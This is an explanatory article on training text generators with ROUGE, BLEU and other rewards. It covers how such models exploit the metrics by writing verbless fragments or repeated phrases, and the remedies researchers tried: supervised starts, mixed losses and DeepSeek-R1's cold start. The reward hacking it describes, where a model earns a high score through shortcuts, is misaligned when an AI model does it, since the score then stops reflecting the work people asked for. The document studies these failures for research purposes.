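# Keeping metric-trained text generators readable: supervised starts, cross-entropy mixing and language-model fluency rewards

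## Why does a model trained on ROUGE or BLEU start writing badly?

A conditional text generator is a neural network that writes a text in response to an input, for example by summarizing an article or translating a sentence. For years, researchers trained these networks mostly to imitate human-written examples. From 2015 on, some added a second stage, in which the network generated its own texts and reinforcement learning raised the probability of those that scored well on an automatic metric such as ROUGE or BLEU. The scores rose, but in some systems the writing became much worse. The fixes researchers tried were forerunners of the KL penalty, which later served the same purpose in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

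### Learning by imitation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design of the period. An encoder turns the input into vectors, and a decoder produces the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the input and the tokens already produced. The generator then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token becomes part of the input to the next step.

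Supervised training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For an input x and a human-written reference text y* of T tokens, the loss is

$$L_{CE}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

A reference token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens, T, and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates left at each step. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) put the perplexity of a good language model on one of their datasets at 50. A network with random parameters would have a perplexity near 10,000, the size of the vocabulary.

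The formula always conditions on the reference's earlier words, even where the model would have produced different ones. This is called teacher forcing. It makes training simple, but at test time the model has no human-written prefix and must continue from its own output. One odd word early on creates a context unlike those in training, which makes the next word more likely to be wrong, and the errors accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch between training and testing exposure bias.

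A second complaint was that the cross-entropy loss gives credit only for the wording of the one summary in the dataset, even though an article has many acceptable summaries (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*). Researchers judged their finished systems by ROUGE and BLEU rather than cross-entropy, so it was natural to try training on those metrics directly.

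### What the scores count

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures overlap with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ignores their order. If the output has c words, the reference has r words, and m words match, then precision is m/c, recall is m/r, and F1, the usual way to combine them, is 2m/(c + r). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

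Lin (2004), who devised ROUGE, presented matches on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) longer than one word as an estimate of fluency. The estimate is loose. In an example from the same presentation, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" score equally on both single words and pairs. ROUGE-L does separate them, because the first output has three of the reference's words in the right order and the second has two.

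BLEU comes from machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it as a cheap stand-in for human judges. It starts from precision, with a safeguard: a word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference. Without that clipping, an output that reads "the" seven times over would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it the output gets 2/7. BLEU computes clipped precisions p₁ to p₄ for n-grams of one to four words, takes their geometric mean, and multiplies by a brevity penalty, since a very short output can have perfect precision:

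$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to score a whole test corpus, and said it needs to agree with human judgement only on average. A fluent phrase such as "East Asian economy" loses points when the references have "economy of East Asia", but this affects all systems alike and averages out when they are compared. BLEU has another problem on single sentences, because its geometric mean is zero if any n-gram length has no match. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each sentence, which GLEU provides by pooling all n-grams of one to four words, computing precision and recall over the pool, and taking the smaller of the two.

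The evidence for BLEU was that its scores closely matched human rankings of three commercial translation programs and two human translators. None of the five was trained on BLEU, so this match was not evidence that the score would also reliably rank texts from a system trained to raise it.

### Turning a count into a training signal

None of these scores can directly replace the cross-entropy loss, because gradient training needs a slope, the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter moves. A small change in θ shifts the probabilities slightly, but the greedy output stays the same until one word changes to another, and then the score jumps. The slope of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

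Policy gradient methods get round this by working with the expected score, the average over all the texts that the model might sample. That average moves smoothly, because the probabilities do. Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The model samples a text yˢ, the metric gives it a reward r(yˢ), and training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(y^s) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

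The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the sampled text yˢ more probable. Supervised training would follow the same gradient if yˢ were a human reference. The bracket in front weights the gradient, so samples that score above the baseline b become more likely and the others less likely.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show that subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the expected update, as long as b does not depend on the sampled text. The b term contributes b·∑∇p(yˢ) on average, which equals b·∇∑p(yˢ). This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. A good baseline also greatly reduces the noise from estimating the update with a single sample.

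Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict the baseline. Rennie and colleagues found something simpler, the score of the model's own greedy output ŷ. Their self-critical loss is

$$L_{RL}(\theta) = -\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\,\log p_\theta(y^s \mid x)$$

The method raises a sample's probability only if the sample scores higher than the output the model would produce at test time. This requires one more pass through the network. On the MSCOCO captioning benchmark, the method raised the best result on CIDEr, an overlap score for captions, from 104.9 to 114.7.

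Self-critical training spread quickly from captions to summaries, and later work mostly changed the baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, reported better results without extra computation by replacing the greedy score with another baseline. Keneshloo and colleagues describe another option: sample several texts for the same input and subtract their mean reward. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) keeps the two training stages, cross-entropy first and then REINFORCE on CIDEr, with the mean reward as baseline.

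### An exploit, worked through

The scores below compare two candidates with the reference "the minister resigned on monday after the vote". One candidate is a good paraphrase, and the other is a series of fragments. The scores count only words, not full stops.

| Score | "the minister quit on monday following the ballot" | "the minister. on monday after. the" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.625 | 0.857 |
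| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.625 | 0.857 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| GLEU | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| BLEU, this sentence alone | 0 | 0.433 |

The paraphrase shares 5 of its 8 words with the reference. All 6 words of the fragments match, so their precision is 1 and their recall is 6/8, and ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 because the matches are in the right order. If a scorer counts the full stops as tokens, the fragments still lead by 0.75 to 0.625 on ROUGE-1 and by 0.385 to 0.269 on GLEU, while both candidates score zero on BLEU. The fragments lose only one match by having no verb, because no term in these formulas depends on whether the words form a sentence.

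Now suppose the paraphrase is the model's greedy output and the fragments are the sample. The self-critical weight under ROUGE-1 is 0.857 − 0.625 = +0.232. The update applies this same weight to every token in the sample, so each becomes more probable in its context, including the misplaced full stop straight after "minister" as well as "monday".

The formula for F1 also explains why the verb goes missing. Adding a word with probability q of matching raises the expected F1 only if q is greater than m/(c + r), which is half the current F1. For the fragments, that threshold is 0.43. The reference might use "resigned", "quit" or "stepped down", and if none of these has a 43% chance of matching, the best policy is to leave the verb out. When F1 is low, the same rule favors adding words. At an F1 of 0.4, any word with more than a 20% chance of matching raises the expected score, and common words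 such as "in" and "and" will often exceed that threshold.

Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser on human summaries of news articles and then on ROUGE-L alone. Its average ROUGE-1 on the test set rose from 38.30 to 41.16. For one article, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race, the supervised model's summary scored 41.58, despite a stray "The Briton." and a garbled claim about Azerbaijan. The reward-trained model's summary scored 50.00, but it began well and then broke down: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." A few isolated words and full stops followed. Short, truncated sentences towards the end were the most common fault in that model's output, and human judges rated its summaries the least readable of the three models they compared.

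Switching to a score with longer n-grams did not help. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

Improving one score doesn't always improve another. On a headline task, Ranzato and colleagues found that a model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the purely supervised model, while a model trained on BLEU reached 9.32. In captioning experiments, Rennie and colleagues found that training on CIDEr also raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR (a further overlap score). But all four metrics compare the output with the same human captions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the writing improved.

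A model can also score far higher on BLEU than good writing does. In tests by Papineni and colleagues, a human translator scored 0.3468 out of a possible 1 against four references, and 0.2571 against two. A model that beats such a score has matched more of the references' n-grams, which does not in itself make its translation better than the human's.

### Three anchors

Paulus and colleagues concluded that a language model's perplexity captures readability better than n-gram overlap does. From here on, "anchor" means any part of training that keeps a reward-trained model close to human-like text.

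KL divergence is the usual measure of how far one model has moved from another. For models p and q, it is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over texts y sampled from p. It is zero when p and q give every text the same probability, and it grows as p favours texts that q makes unlikely. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number.

Before anyone in this line of work penalised that quantity directly, researchers relied on three anchors:

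- A supervised start means training the model with cross-entropy first and beginning reinforcement learning from the result.
- A mixed loss keeps the cross-entropy loss in play during reinforcement learning, as a weighted sum with the reward loss.
- A fluency reward pays the model for text to which a language model gives high probability.

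## How far does starting from a supervised model protect the text?

The metric-trained generators described so far all learned from human examples before they were trained on a reward. Supervised training was originally added because reinforcement learning made no progress without it, and readability had little to do with the choice. Starting with readable text also gives a model some protection against writing badly, but this protection is limited because nothing in the reward loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

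### Why a random start fails

REINFORCE learns only from texts that the model samples, so the model has to produce a high-reward text before training can make that text more likely. Ranzato and colleagues count W^T possible outputs, where W is the vocabulary size (about 10,000 words) and T is the length of the text (10 to 30 words). A ten-word headline therefore has around 10⁴⁰ possible versions. A network with random parameters spreads its probability almost evenly over them, so its perplexity is close to the vocabulary size.

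Their headline task shows how rarely a random model would be rewarded. It had a target vocabulary of 6,828 words, 179,414 training pairs, and ROUGE-2 as the reward. Suppose the reference has ten words and the model samples ten words at random. Each of the nine adjacent pairs in the sample can match any of the nine in the reference, with probability 1 in 6,828² for each comparison. About one sample in 575,000 would get a nonzero reward, or one in about three passes through the training set. Because all the other samples score zero, the baseline soon predicts zero too, and the difference r − b, which drives the update, disappears.

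After a correct prefix, a trained model with a perplexity of 50 typically gives the reference's next word a probability of 1/50, compared with 1/10,000 for an untrained model. For the next two words together, the probabilities are 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 100 million. Many of the trained model's samples therefore earn some reward, and training can make the better ones more likely.

Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE from a random start but could not get it to converge in a reasonable time. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) give the same explanation for translation in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*: a randomly initialized model samples no outputs with a reward above zero.

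### MIXER, step by step

The solution that Ranzato and colleagues proposed was MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). It hands the text over to reinforcement learning gradually, from the last words backwards:

1. Train with cross-entropy alone for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), or 25 for translation.
2. For the next five epochs, keep cross-entropy on everything except the last two words (three for translation). The model reads the human reference up to that point and samples the remaining words itself. The metric scores the completed text, and REINFORCE updates the sampled words.
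3. Move the boundary back by another two or three words, train for five more epochs, and repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

In the early stages, the model only has to finish a sentence that a person began. Two words allow about 10⁸ combinations instead of 10⁴⁰, and the model already gives a few of them higher probability. Headlines had at most 15 words, so replacing cross-entropy completely takes about eight stages, or 40 epochs. MIXER thus mixes the two losses only temporarily and by position in the text, whereas the weighted loss that later researchers used keeps both throughout.

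The test scores below are for greedy outputs. They include a third method, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), which feeds the model some of its own predictions during training but keeps the cross-entropy loss.

| Task and score | Cross-entropy | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

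DAD reduces exposure bias without using a reward, so it helps to separate the effect of training a model on its own output from the effect of MIXER's metric reward. In translation, DAD gained 2.38 points and MIXER gained 2.99, so most of MIXER's improvement there may have come from training on its own output. On headlines, DAD lost 0.83 points while MIXER gained 3.21, which suggests that the metric reward caused the gain.

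Headline generation is also the task on which training for ROUGE lowered the BLEU score, an early sign of exploitation. When Ranzato and colleagues trained MIXER on BLEU, this did not lower its ROUGE-2 score, which was 15.1, compared with 13.01 for the cross-entropy model. This is probably because they computed ROUGE-2 as recall only. Extra words do not lower recall, but BLEU penalises them because it is based on precision.

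The MIXER experiments included no human ratings, so we can't tell from the higher scores whether the headlines were better written. The printed examples are mostly fluent but not always accurate. In one article, the Greek prime minister warned of bankruptcy unless the country took radical measures. MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures". The cross-entropy model's headline was less grammatical and had Greece warning "measures" to do something to its finances.

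### How much the schedule matters

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) reimplemented MIXER in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* and reproduced its BLEU result on captions, but found it very sensitive to the handover schedule, the learning rate, and the settings of the model that predicts the baseline. When they trained it on a weighted sum of four caption metrics, its CIDEr score was 0.924, below the supervised model's 0.947. A different optimiser raised the score to 0.991, but this was the best of ten runs with different settings.

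Liu and colleagues blamed the way MIXER assigns credit. MIXER gives every sampled word the score of the whole text, so a good word in a poor caption gets the same reward as the bad ones. The team instead estimated each word's value by completing the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores. They kept the supervised start but switched directly from cross-entropy to the reward, without MIXER's gradual transition. One run reached a CIDEr score of 1.013, and repeated runs gave similar results.

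Ranzato and colleagues thought the gradual schedule was important for all their tasks. The later result suggests that the schedule mainly compensated for noisy credit assignment, and that a supervised start is enough to get training going when credit is estimated more accurately.

### A start is not a constraint

Once training switches to the reward, the loss has no term involving the starting model. The supervised start determines which texts the model samples first, but each update changes what it samples next. After thousands of updates, the model may often produce texts that the starting model would almost never have written.

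Liu and colleagues found that starting from a supervised captioner did not keep the text readable when they then trained it on SPICE alone. SPICE is a metric that breaks captions down into objects, attributes and relations and compares them with those in human captions. It was attractive because it agreed with human ratings better than older caption metrics did. For a photograph of a fire engine, the supervised model had written a grammatical but mistaken caption, "a red and white bus is driving down the street". The SPICE-trained model's caption also mentioned a bus, but then continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" until it reached the length limit.

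Liu and colleagues therefore distinguished two requirements for a metric. It should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and it should not give high scores to other captions. SPICE met only the first.

Liu and colleagues remedied the problem with a better reward, SPIDEr, which adds the overlap score CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight. They then had people rate captions for 492 images. Raters judged 38% of the supervised model's captions to be at least "okay", compared with 87% of human-written captions. Models trained on SPIDEr or on the four-metric sum both did significantly better than the supervised model. The SPIDEr model led the four-metric model by 4 percentage points, even though it scored lower on all the standard metrics.

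So a model whose only safeguard is its supervised start can improve in human ratings if the reward is reasonably good. However, the rating scale defined quality mostly by how correctly and completely the caption described the image, so the result is stronger evidence about content than about writing.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) made the general argument against relying on a supervised start, which is that reinforcement learning in MIXER and similar systems overwrites what the model learned from data. This is acceptable if the reward covers everything that matters, since supervised training then only has to give the model a good starting point. Otherwise, the model can lose qualities that the reward leaves out. Their method penalises divergence from a frozen copy of the supervised model.

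Jaques and colleagues tested that method on melodies and molecules, so for text systems the objection was an untested argument. But the summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L supports the objection, because it also started from a supervised model and its summaries still broke down into fragments.

### Does the reward teach the model anything new?

By contrast, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that reinforcement learning changes a translation model so little that the content of the reward hardly matters. They thought the gains might come from sharpening preferences the supervised model already had.

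They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE on BLEU, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every sample, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward can change the model even though the expected update is zero (the same reason a baseline does not change the expected update), because training takes individual steps rather than the average one. Suppose the model gives its most probable word a probability of 0.6. In 60% of steps it samples that word, and the update raises the word's score by an amount proportional to 0.4. In the other 40% it samples a different word, and the update lowers the score by an amount proportional to 0.6. These changes cancel on average, but most steps raise the score of the word that was already most probable. Choshen and colleagues found that single steps of this kind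 were far more likely to raise the total probability of the ten most probable words than to lower it. They called the growing concentration the peakiness effect.

They also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words the model initially ranked highest, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 steps, the correct word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million steps. When the correct word was not already first in their real model, it was fourth or lower about half the time.

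If this were always true, a supervised start would be a very strong anchor, but reinforcement learning would have little to offer. Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied that it depends on how much the model can still learn from the reward. In one experiment, they trained a model on translations of TED talks and then applied a BLEU reward on the same kind of text. In another, they trained it on a different collection and used the reward to adapt it to TED talks. The figures below are BLEU scores, which are comparable only within a column because the models and test sets differ between columns.

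| Training | Choshen and colleagues | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, same kind of text | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 30.31 | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 30.72 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, best policy gradient result | 30.73 | 34.51 | 24.86 |

On familiar text, even an informative reward gained only about 0.4 BLEU with policy gradient, so it had little room to beat a constant one. On new text it gained 4.5 BLEU. Minimum risk training, a related method that samples five translations of each sentence and compares their rewards, gained 6.7. The constant reward gave no useful gain in either setting, even though on new text it concentrated the probabilities more than any other method. Concentrating the probabilities therefore doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

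Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked words could rise. A higher sampling temperature helped by flattening the probabilities, so that the model tried unlikely words more often. Subtracting a baseline from the reward also helped, because training could then lower the probability of poor samples as well as raise that of good ones. In the experiments by Choshen and colleagues, a baseline that centred the rewards on zero had stopped the model from learning at all, which they took as a sign that the reward was not driving the learning. The two groups never reconciled these results.

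The reply shows that rewards can matter, but it does not refute the original result for models that are already close to their best. The supervised start held the model in place when the reward had little to add, but did not stop it from moving a long way when the reward was informative. That movement was welcome in these experiments because BLEU was a proxy for the translations the researchers wanted. However, a supervised start would also leave a model free to follow a flawed metric, which limits its value as a safeguard. Neither group asked people to rate the translations.

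### Cold starts in reasoning models

The question came up again in 2025 with models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The base model had already learned from a vast amount of web text and books, so reinforcement learning did not start from random weights. But DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised training on example answers because the developers thought human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

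The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each question (here 16) and scores each one relative to the group's mean. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, neither of which affected the reward.

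R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty, with a small coefficient of 0.001. But every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. They did this about 25 times over 10,400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but didn't tie it to its starting point.

For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a supervised start, which they called a cold start. They trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these were R1-Zero's own outputs, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. Reinforcement learning followed, then another round of supervised training on a much larger dataset, and then a final stage of reinforcement learning. Selected results from *DeepSeek-R1*, in per cent, show what changed along the way:

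| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics, which the developers attributed to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss on AIME, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the cold start, and none of these benchmarks measures how readable the reasoning is.

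The cold start did not settle the language problem by itself. During the first reinforcement learning stage, the developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A chain of 200 words with 20 in the wrong language would score 0.9. The developers added this score directly to the rest of the reward. When they tested it separately, they found that it slightly reduced performance, which they accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read. The score counts only which language the words are in, so a shuffled list of English words would score a perfect 1. Anything else that makes reasoning readable has to come from the supervised data or from another part of the reward.

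They still report frequent language mixing in the second reinforcement learning stage, particularly when the prompts covered several languages. They also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 in that stage, because higher values produced incoherent text. They used the reward models for human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward through shortcuts. Stopping early can also keep a model close to its starting point, since how far it moves depends partly on the number of updates.

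Researchers also still use a supervised start for its original purpose, to teach a model something it would rarely sample on its own. *R3S* (2026) trains models to reason in several languages. The smallest model was much weaker than the others at writing in the target languages, so the researchers first trained it for two epochs on a larger model's answers, keeping only those that were correct and in the right language. The two stronger models went straight to reinforcement learning.

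### Does on-policy training stay close by itself?

A supervised start may protect the text more than the objection by Jaques and colleagues suggests. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting model even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained models kept almost all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost much more.

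The difference tracked the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own samples. It can only reinforce answers that it already gives some probability, whereas supervised examples may come from anywhere. They also tested whether the advantage comes from pushing down wrong answers instead. When they trained the model only on its own correct samples, it still stayed close to its starting point. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources drifted about as much as one trained with supervision.

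A small example shows the theory behind this. Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.3, B with 0.1 and C with 0.6, and only A and B are correct. Discarding C and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. The KL divergence of this new model from the starting model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. A model that always answered B would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Among all models that are always correct, the rescaled one is the closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest such model.

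The distance still depends on how often the starting model succeeds. If only one sample in 1,000 is correct, even the closest model that is always correct diverges from it by log(1,000), or about 6.9. The experiments measured retained abilities rather than readability. They also used fairly small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of much larger ones is unknown.

R1-Zero's base model had never learned to reason in a single language, so R1-Zero is not a clear counterexample. The result still suggests why a cold start can help when the reward depends only on the final answer. Many texts lead to a correct answer, and training should favour those that the starting model already tends to write, which will be readable if the model starts out writing readable text.

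A preference for the closest of several equally good solutions helps much less with ROUGE and BLEU, because two different texts seldom score exactly the same. The theorem also does not cover graded scores like these. In the example about the minister's resignation, the fragments outscored the readable paraphrase, so this preference cannot protect the paraphrase.

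## How does adding cross-entropy to the reward loss work?

With a mixed loss, the model keeps training on the reference texts while it learns from the reward, whereas a supervised start provides no further training signal once reward training begins. A mixing weight sets how much the cross-entropy and reward terms each count.

### Two versions of the formula

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a translation model with cross-entropy until it converged. They then refined it by maximising

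$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] + 0.017\,\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Training minimises L_RL + 0.017 L_CE, where L_RL is the reward loss and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. The reward r is GLEU, and the baseline is the mean score of 15 samples. Refinement stopped when BLEU on held-out sentences no longer improved.

Paulus and colleagues wrote their loss for summaries as a weighted average:

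$$L_{mixed}(\theta) = \gamma\, L_{RL}(\theta) + (1-\gamma)\, L_{CE}(\theta), \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Dividing this by γ doesn't move the minimum and gives the same form as Google's, with a weight of 0.0016 instead of 0.017.

Google's team added the cross-entropy term "to further stabilize training", while Paulus and colleagues added it to make the summaries more readable. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that cross-entropy already trains a language model that predicts each word from the article and the preceding words, so keeping it in the loss should make the summaries more natural.

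### The push on a single word

At each step the network gives every word v in the vocabulary a raw score z_v. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so that

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = w] - p_v$$

The bracket 1[v = w] is 1 when v is w and 0 otherwise. Making w more probable therefore raises w's score in proportion to 1 − p_w and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability.

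Both halves of the mixed loss use this rule. In the cross-entropy loss, w is the reference word. In the reward loss, w is the word that the model sampled, and the whole push is multiplied by the advantage A, the amount by which the sampled text beats the baseline:

$$\text{supervised push: } (1-\gamma)\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y^*_t]-p_v\big) \qquad \text{reward push: } \gamma A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y^s_t]-p_v\big)$$

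Suppose ROUGE runs from 0 to 1. With the weight Paulus and colleagues used, the supervised factor is 0.0016, so the reward factor matches it when the advantage is also about 0.0016. When a sample beats the baseline by 0.05, the reward factor is 0.9984 × 0.05, or about 31 times the supervised factor.

The terms in brackets narrow that gap, because a model mostly samples words to which it already gives a high probability. If the sampled word has a probability of 0.9 and the reference word has a probability of 0.05, the reward push on the sampled word is 0.0050 and the supervised push on the reference word is 0.0015, so the ratio falls from 31 to about 3.

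Reward pushes also change sign. The same word may appear in one sample that beats the baseline and in another that falls short of it, and the two pushes largely cancel. The supervised push has the same direction every time the training example comes round, and it fades only as the model comes to agree with the reference. Averaged over many samples, the reward push on a word v is

$$\gamma\, p_v\,(Q_v - V)$$

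where Q_v is the mean reward of the texts that continue with v, and V is the mean reward over all continuations. If every likely word leads to about the same score, the average is close to zero however large the individual pushes are.

A cross-entropy weight of 0.0016 could matter partly because one word changes a long summary's ROUGE score by only a few thousandths of a point on a 0-to-1 scale, so a small, steady supervised push can offset most of the reward's effect. For example, a 53-word summary that shares 20 words, in order, with a 53-word reference has a ROUGE-L of 40/106, or 0.377. Leaving out one unmatched verb raises it to 40/105, or 0.381. If the model is evenly split between writing the verb and putting a full stop in its place, the average reward push towards the full stop is 0.25 × 0.0036 × 0.9984, or 0.0009. The reference has some word other than a full stop at that point,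 so the supervised push away from the full stop is 0.0016 × 0.5, or 0.0008, which nearly balances the reward push.

Each word changes the score much more in a short text. In the eight-word example about the minister, the fragments scored 0.232 higher, and the same supervised term would do little to offset a gain that large.

### Why a weight does not carry over

The weight of 0.0016 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. If ROUGE ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every advantage would be 100 times larger, and the supervised term would have almost no effect at the same γ.

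Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization*, used the same formula as Paulus and colleagues on the same two news collections, also to keep the summaries fluent. They tried γ at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and 0.97 gave the largest gains in almost all their models. That value gives cross-entropy 19 times as much weight, relative to the reward loss, as Paulus and colleagues gave it. They also used a different network and proposed rewarding each sentence separately for the ROUGE it adds, which splits one large reward into several small ones.

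In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) gave cross-entropy a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α. Their best α was 0.3, but the difference from Google's 0.017 is smaller than it looks because they multiplied each sentence's BLEU score by the length of the reference, so a 25-word sentence could earn up to 25 instead of 1. They also dropped the baseline after finding that it made almost no difference to BLEU. Without a baseline, a sample's whole score counts as its advantage, so the update pushes up the probability of even a poor translation.

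The table compares the four settings on one hypothetical example, a sampled 25-word text that scores 0.30 on the metric. For settings that use a baseline, the baseline is 0.25. The factors are calculated from the printed formulas for the first word of the sample.

| System | Reward factor | Supervised factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 0.9984 × 0.05 = 0.050 | 0.0016 | 31 |
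| Celikyilmaz and colleagues | 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues (Google) | 0.05 | 0.017 | 2.9 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | 0.7 × 25 × 0.30 = 5.25 | 0.3 | 17.5 |

With a baseline, the last row would be 0.7 × 25 × 0.05 / 0.3 = 2.9, so weights of 0.017 and 0.3 would give the same balance.

The balance between the two losses also depends on whether each is summed or averaged over tokens. Paulus and colleagues sum both over the words of the summary. If someone copied their γ and still summed the reward loss, but averaged the cross-entropy over 53 words, the supervised term would be 53 times weaker.

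So each team has to search for its own mixing weight, α. Wu, Tian and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on three translation tasks. Moving from 0 to 0.3 raised BLEU from 27.23 to 27.48 for English–German, from 34.47 to 34.63 for English–Chinese, and from 24.72 to 25.04 for Chinese–English. Higher values brought no further gain. These improvements are small. The search also picks the weight that scores best on the metric, which may not produce the best writing.

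### After the first odd word

The supervised term introduces exposure bias whatever its weight, because it never trains the model to continue from its own mistakes.

In the earlier example, the reference was "the minister resigned on monday after the vote" and the model wrote "the minister. on monday after. the". Cross-entropy acts on the first mistake: the reference also begins "the minister", so training raises the probability of "resigned" at that point and lowers that of the full stop. But no prefix of the reference contains "the minister.", so cross-entropy doesn't train the model how to continue from there. The reward loss does train the model on such prefixes, because they occur in its samples, but ROUGE rewards "on monday" whether or not it is part of a sentence, so neither term directly penalises bad English after an odd beginning.

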